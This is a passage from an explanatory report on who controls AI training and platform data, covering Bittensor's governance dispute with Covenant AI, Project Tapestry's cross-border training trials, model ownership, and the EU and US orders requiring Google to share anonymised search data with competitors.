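Bittensor's rules already concentrate some of the rewards. If a subnet had 256 participants who split their 82% of the tokens equally, each would get about 0.32%, while the owner would get 18%, or about 56 times as much. Validators' scores can also influence a miner's income, much as a platform's ranking can decide what a seller earns.

A more serious doubt arose in April 2026, when Covenant AI, whose model had been Bittensor's best-known success, announced that it was leaving the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of effectively controlling the network's three-part governing body and making changes on his own, according to Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre*. Dare also alleged that Steeves had stopped the payments to Covenant's subnets and sold large amounts of TAO, Bittensor's token,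 to pressure the company. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that the token fell by 15%. Steeves said he had no power to suspend the payments and had not forced Covenant out, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

The public accounts do not show who was right. But Covenant's complaint closely resembles those that app developers have made about Facebook and Twitter, and using a blockchain did not prevent the dispute. Li, Jin and colleagues strongly favour combining AI with blockchains in *Counterweights and Complementarities* (2026), but accept that a blockchain does not guarantee decentralisation, which depends on how people design and govern the network.

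Days later, Steeves launched a replacement called Teutonic on the subnet where Covenant had trained its model. Competitors submit complete models, and the one that best predicts 10,000 samples of text takes all of the subnet's rewards until another beats it, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*. This avoids exchanging updates over slow connections, but competitors no longer pool their computers within a round. A winner-takes-all contest probably favours whoever can afford the most chips. The contest has produced a model with 10 billion parameters, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. A second model, with 110 billion parameters, had not yet been trained when greyAll posted a copy of its random starting parameters in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*. Steeves has said he wants to reach one trillion parameters.

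### Training across countries

Project Tapestry tries to train models by pooling computers in several countries while keeping each country's sensitive data within its borders. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched the project in April with the AI researcher Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. In June the alliance announced that BharatGen, an Indian AI company, would anchor the project and help lead its work on distributed training.

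LeCun complains that people everywhere can download open models but very few have any say in making them. Under Tapestry, partners can give some data to a central collection for training the shared model. They keep sensitive data on their own computers, train the model there, and send only its parameters to a central team that combines them. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, LeCun described this as one possible way for countries to work together while keeping control of their data.

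AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports the first results, from 1 September. Four sites in India, Australia and the US trained and tuned shared models without moving any training data. Merging the models half as often, for the same total training, made the result about a third worse. This looks much less encouraging than the DiLoCo experiments, in which sites could work alone for 500 steps with little loss. The sites' data may explain the difference, since models trained on different languages and subjects could diverge faster than models trained on random shares of the same text.

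Unequal equipment caused trouble too. The Indian site had more computing power and a better connection than the Australian one, so it finished processing its data first and received only a couple of updates from the Australian site. A partnership between countries could easily end up with the rich partner's model plus a few contributions from the others. However, when one site lost its connection, the others carried on with the latest version they had.

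The project also tried to adapt models to local cultures. Further training on local material changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. This is a problem for a project that promises countries AI aligned to their own priorities.

The AI Alliance plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. It could attempt one at the scale of the leading models from summer 2027, if the partners can find enough money, computing power and data. The experiments so far test the method of cooperation and provide little evidence of whether the partners could afford a model that large.

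### Who owns the finished model?

| Scheme | Where the data is | Who supplies the computing | Who directs the training | Who gets the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard | On users' phones | Users and Google | Google | Google |
| Covenant-72B | Public web text, copied to participants | Paid strangers | Covenant AI | Anyone, under an open licence |
| Marin | A central collection | A donor | An open project | Anyone, once published |
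| Tapestry | Partly central, partly with each partner | The partners | A central team, under shared governance | The partners, who can each make and own a version |

Covenant's miners supplied the chips, but Covenant AI chose the text, the design and the training schedule. The miners earned tokens, which gave them no special rights over the model. The company released the model under the Apache licence, which lets anyone, including the miners, copy, change and sell it. The licence also meant that neither side could withdraw the model from the public when Covenant left Bittensor.

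An open licence spreads the benefits of using a model more widely than the profits from selling access to it. Google and miners are equally free to sell access to Covenant-72B, but Google is better placed to do so. At two bytes per parameter, the model needs 144 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has, so most people who wanted to use it would have to rent it from a company with suitable machines.

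If a model were split so that each contributor held only a few layers, nobody could run it alone, and the group could charge for its use and divide the income. That would give contributors much closer to real ownership than tokens do. But the model would have to stay closed, and a few members who held all the layers between them could copy it and leave.

Tapestry promises each partner full ownership of any version it makes from the shared model, and describes that model as having many owners. In the autumn of 2026, its partners were still setting up a legal entity and rules for governing it. They will have to decide what happens if a country withdraws after the model has been trained on its data, and whether a partner with 1,000 chips gets the same vote as one with 100,000.

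## Can law open the data without a decentralised design?

A law can make a platform share its data without changing who owns or runs the platform. The European Union is requiring this of Google Search, and a US court has ordered something similar. Both orders cover records of searches and clicks, which open social networks don't publish. By early December 2026, competitors in Europe had received almost none of this data, and Google was challenging both orders in court.

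### Why almost nobody bought Google's first dataset

The EU's 2022 Digital Markets Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Under Article 6(11), a gatekeeper with a search engine must give competing search engines its "ranking, query, click and view data" on fair terms, after anonymising any personal data. Google is the only gatekeeper in search (*Rolling with the Punches*, Wolters Kluwer, 2026).

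Google began offering a dataset in March 2024, when the duty took effect. More than two years later, the dataset had one customer, which had bought only a small sample, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

The main problem was a privacy rule under which Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text within 13 months. If 100 signed-in people look up the same bus route but split evenly among ten wordings, Google withholds all 100 searches because no wording reaches 30 users. Google also withholds a query typed by 50 people if only half of them are signed in.

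Over 13 months, 80% to 90% of distinct queries each come from only one user, so even a two-user minimum would remove most of them. Google's rule, together with a second one for individual results, removed 90% to 100% of distinct queries but only 30% to 40% of all searches. For example, if people type 950 queries once each and another 50 queries 38 times each, removing the 950 takes out 95% of the distinct queries but only a third of the 2,850 searches.

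What was left was mostly popular queries, which, as the Cliqz experiment suggested, are the ones a competitor needs least help with.

### What the decision of July 2026 requires

On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted decision C(2026) 5091, which sets out how Google must comply. The decision is binding, but it does not find that Google broke the law and imposes no fine.

The decision replaces the test on whole queries with a test on their parts. Software first picks out full names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, then splits the rest into words. A query passes if each of its parts has appeared in searches by more than 50 signed-in users in Europe over 13 months. Even if only one person has ever typed "bus from dundrum to red cow", the query passes because each word is common. Parcel tracking numbers and many spelling mistakes fail. This test removes 10% to 20% of distinct queries.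 A separate rule removes the longest 5% in each language, which tend to include text that people pasted in by accident.

Google had proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. In one example, a query about a bus became "dundrum to red cow", which no longer mentions a bus, although Google's software scored the two queries as 97% similar.

The table compares the old dataset with the new one, using figures from PPC Land.

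| | Google's offer from 2024 | Decision of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Quarterly totals | Individual searches, in random order |
| Age on arrival | 4.5 months on average | As fresh as technically feasible, but at least seven days |
| Location | Country | Region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people, where enough people searched |
| User behaviour | Number of clicks | Order and length of clicks, returns to the results page, scrolling and hovering |
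| Length of access | Up to three years | Up to five years for each company |
| Price | €1.50 to €9 per thousand queries | Google's added costs plus a capped return |

The extra detail about behaviour matters because a click alone reveals little. In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, Ted, a privacy researcher whom the Commission paid to help design the method, describes searching for "grand prix", clicking on nothing and then searching for "grand prix attack", a chess opening. Ted returned from a chess.com page after 1.5 seconds but spent 37.8 seconds on a Reddit page. A search engine could learn from this that some people who type "grand prix" want chess, and that the Reddit page may be more useful.

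Under the decision, Google would link these two searches because the second contains the first, but it may link no more than three in a row. It must also replace exact times with ranges. Competitors therefore won't see anyone's search history, but Google can still use it. Schäfer and Sapi found that Yahoo learned more from each searcher when it knew more about individuals, so Google would keep part of its advantage.

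The data includes how people interact with adverts, but not which websites the adverts link to. It also covers Google's AI-written summaries and AI Mode. The Commission considers the Gemini chatbot another way to access Google Search, but has postponed deciding how Google should share Gemini's data.

### Who can get the data, and at what price

Google argued that chatbots are virtual assistants and so have no right to the data. The Commission disagreed, because a chatbot that searches the web has to find and rank pages like any other search engine. ChatGPT, with 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, could therefore qualify. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers on the decision, explains that companies may use the data only to improve their search services and cannot train general-purpose AI models on it. The decision could help a chatbot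 find better web pages, but it would not reduce any advantage platforms may have in training language models.

To get access to the data, a company must have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have run a search service there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. It must keep the data apart from its other records, delete it after 13 months, and pass an independent audit before it gets access and every year afterwards.

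These conditions keep out people who might invent a search engine just to obtain the data, but also some of the small newcomers that could gain most from it. The Commission suggests that larger recipients could pass on some of the benefit by supplying better search results to smaller companies.

The old dataset cost about €3.3 million a quarter for a company with between €50 million and €500 million in European search revenue. A company earning €60 million would have spent more than a fifth of that revenue on a year of data. Google now has to charge its costs of sharing the data, plus a limited return on the capital this requires. It may sometimes add a margin for very large companies, presumably including Microsoft.

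The recipients split the shared running costs equally. If these came to €4 million a year and eight companies took part, each company's share would be €500,000, regardless of its size. With only two, each share would be €2 million. Low take-up could make the data expensive again, though probably less so than before.

The cost-based price gives Google little reason to want customers. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* compares the decision with patent licensing, where the owner earns more by finding more licensees and the main danger is overcharging. Here Google earns almost nothing from a licence and helps a competitor by granting one, so it has a reason to delay or to make the data less useful. Google also checks whether applicants meet the conditions, including whether a hostile foreign state controls them. According to the article, that is a job for public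 authorities.

Google must share data from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google promised samples from 16 November 2026 on its programme page, including a free sample of 1,000 rows and a paid sample of 5% of the full dataset.

### Would the searches stay anonymous?

Google's response, *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, warns that the decision would expose people's private searches to "unfamiliar companies" without proper anonymisation and without users' knowledge or consent. In April, Google had told journalists that its security team needed less than two hours to link searches to named users under the Commission's draft rules.

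People have good reason to worry about search logs. In 2006 AOL published logs with the names replaced by numbers. Because each person kept the same number, journalists could work out who one woman was by combining her searches about a local landscaper, a surname and a housing development.

The decision tries to prevent this by removing the numbers and mixing everyone's searches together. At least 1,000 signed-in users must share a language, location and type of device on a given day. If they don't, Google gives only the country, and if the group is still too small, it removes the searches. Someone who knows that a neighbour searches in Polish on a tablet would see the searches of at least 1,000 people, with little to show which were the neighbour's.

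The Commission's experts tested whether an attacker could link one person's searches. For searches on similar topics, in groups of 1,000, the success rate was as low as 10%. For unrelated searches, it was close to guessing. For very similar searches in groups of 5,000, it was about 50%, which the Commission corrected from the 20% first reported. Even so, linking two nearly identical searches reveals little, and the AOL case depended on linking unrelated ones.

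According to the Commission, Google's tests involved 10 to 15 engineers over at least two months, without the security controls that recipients must have. Google picked out the worst cases and did not show that an attacker could identify people at scale or find a chosen person. Ted accepts that a few searches may still be identifiable and says the contracts and audits are meant to deal with that risk. This seems a reasonable standard for audited companies, but it may not protect the people who made those few searches.

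Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Ted worked for the Commission, and Google confirmed that it had paid several people who responded to the public consultation. Others also criticised the draft. TechRadar reported that the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik called it one of Europe's biggest risks of the year. A representative of Brave, a search engine that could apply for the data, agreed that the draft did not protect users. Brave also sells search results to other companies, so it may not want those companies to get the data cheaply.

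The Commission tightened the rules after these complaints. It raised the minimum group size from 50 to 1,000 and removed exact times and the sizes of items on the screen, which could have helped identify a device. The Wolters Kluwer article on the final decision notes that a query made entirely of common words still passes the test, even if the combination is unique and points to one person.

In May, the chair of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, sent the Commission comments on the draft (Talus, 2026). The board welcomed several of the measures but made explicit that this was not a general endorsement. It wanted changes to the data itself to remove most of the risk, with contracts covering only what remained. It also noted that including chatbots could affect how someone might identify users. The final decision gives the technical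 measures "a prominent role", much as the board had asked.

Anonymisation under Article 6(11) protects only the person who searches. If Alice looks up Bob, the data must not reveal Alice, but it may contain Bob's name if enough other people have searched for him. Recipients must still handle his name under ordinary privacy law. Other people's records expose Bob and he has no say in it, much as Ben exposed Ana when he sold his data.

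On 29 September 2026 Google challenged the order at the EU's General Court and asked the court to suspend it, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). One of Google's grounds is lack of user consent (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). The request to suspend the order, which appeared to be still pending in early December, matters because nobody can take search data back once competitors have learned from it.

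### What the US court ordered

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled against Google a year earlier, ordered it to share data with "qualified competitors". To qualify, a company must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to national security. The governments that sued Google decide who qualifies, with advice from a technical committee, whereas in Europe Google makes the first check.

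Google must provide a single copy of some of its index data, such as the addresses of web pages and when it last visited them. It must also share some records of how people interact with search results, but not its advertising data. As in Europe, the price is based on cost. The European order looks more useful for fast-moving subjects because it provides new data every day, while the copy of the index would save a newcomer part of the expense of finding pages.

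The US order also requires Google to offer syndicated search results and text adverts, which qualified competitors can display while they develop their own technology. The terms are largely Google's ordinary commercial ones. The EU decision imposes no such duty. A competitor might well want both the data and the syndicated results, since the Chinese company that Lei and colleagues studied benefited from the market leader's finished suggestions but seemed to improve faster without them.

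Google filed its appeal on 16 January 2026. PYMNTS reported that Google also asked to pause the remedies and argued that Mehta had given too little weight to the speed of innovation and the competition it faces. The US government has appealed too, over the advertising revenue Google may still share with Apple and others. The appeals court had not ruled by early December 2026.

If Allcott and colleagues are right that Google's data would barely help Bing, the government's appeal could matter more to Microsoft than the data. A search engine the size of Cliqz has more to gain from the data, if it can meet the conditions.

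### Moving data and connecting services

EU law also lets people move their own data. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given them the right to receive their data in a form other services can read. The Digital Markets Act also requires gatekeepers to provide continuous, real-time access to this data.

*Data Portability between Online Services* (Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues, 2021) examined how 182 services let people export and import data. The most popular services let people export more data and offered more ways to import it than less popular ones did. This is surprising, since large companies have more to lose when people leave. But an exported file is not much use unless another service can read it, and the smaller services often couldn't. The right to data portability is probably most useful for things like photos, playlists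 and chatbot histories, which are useful to one person on any service. A new search engine, however, would have to persuade a huge number of people to send in their search histories before it could learn about rare queries from them.

Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper to let other messaging services connect to its own if they ask, starting with messages between two people and adding groups and calls later. People find WhatsApp hard to leave mainly because their contacts use it, and this requirement directly addresses that.

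Take-up has been slow. In November 2025 Meta announced that WhatsApp users in Europe would be able to exchange messages with users of two little-known apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. The better-known Signal and Threema had said they did not want to connect because it could weaken their users' privacy. WhatsApp users must also opt in. If someone has 200 WhatsApp contacts and 10% of them opt in, that person can reach only 20 from a new app, which is hardly enough to make leaving WhatsApp practical.

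Other parts of the Act have produced modest gains for Google's rivals. PPC Land reports that Firefox gained 6 million users in the EU, and cites an analysis that found the Act's earlier measures had done more for Firefox and Bing than for European challengers. Google still had about 90% of searches.

### When privacy law favours large companies

Privacy and competition can conflict. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for tasks such as showing adverts or counting visitors. Within a week of the GDPR taking effect in May 2018, the sites were using 15% fewer of these vendors for EU visitors.

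Fewer companies received people's data, which was good for privacy. But websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among the vendors rose by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase. Perhaps websites trusted large companies to comply with the law, or found them harder to do without.

The overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, although the effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. The study therefore shows that a privacy law can reduce the number of companies holding people's data while strengthening the biggest ones, but not that it entrenches them permanently.

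The audits for Google's search data could work in a similar way. If an audit cost €200,000, that would be €4 per user for a search engine with 50,000 users and about a tenth of a cent per user for ChatGPT. Cheaper audits would help small companies but might also make leaks more likely.

### What law and protocols can each reach

The law can compel an unwilling company to share its data. No protocol could have obtained Google's search logs, because Google has no commercial reason to publish them and its users would not want to publish their own. A government can also decide who receives the data and how they may use it, and order audits. In contrast, there is no way to stop people from training models on Bluesky's public stream, which anyone can read.

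This control makes access to the data slower and less open. The EU passed its law in 2022 and expects competitors to get useful data in 2027, if the court does not intervene. A student with an idea for a better way to rank Bluesky posts can start right away, but would need 50,000 users and an auditor before getting data to build a search engine.

Legal duties also apply only within the jurisdiction that imposes them. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) calls the EU's measures a useful model for other jurisdictions, but each would have to pass and defend its own rules. The data protection board warned that the same safeguards might not be enough under different laws. Software that follows an open protocol works the same way across countries, although local law still applies to whoever runs it.

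Data-sharing orders leave Google in charge of its own service. It would still decide how to rank results and how many adverts to show, constrained mainly by the risk that people could leave for a better competitor. On Mastodon, people can move to a server with different rules, or start one. Someone who objects to how a platform uses its power over speech therefore gains more from a protocol than from a data-sharing order, provided they can reach the people they want to talk to through it.

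The two approaches can also work together, since a law can require a platform to use an open protocol. Article 7 doesn't require this and lets each gatekeeper publish its own technical terms, so a small messaging app has to make separate arrangements with each gatekeeper it wants to connect to. The Act also calls for the Commission to consider extending the duty to social networks. If the duty were extended and included a common protocol, people on Mastodon could follow friends who are still on Facebook, which neither Mastodon's volunteers nor a copy of Facebook's data could make possible.
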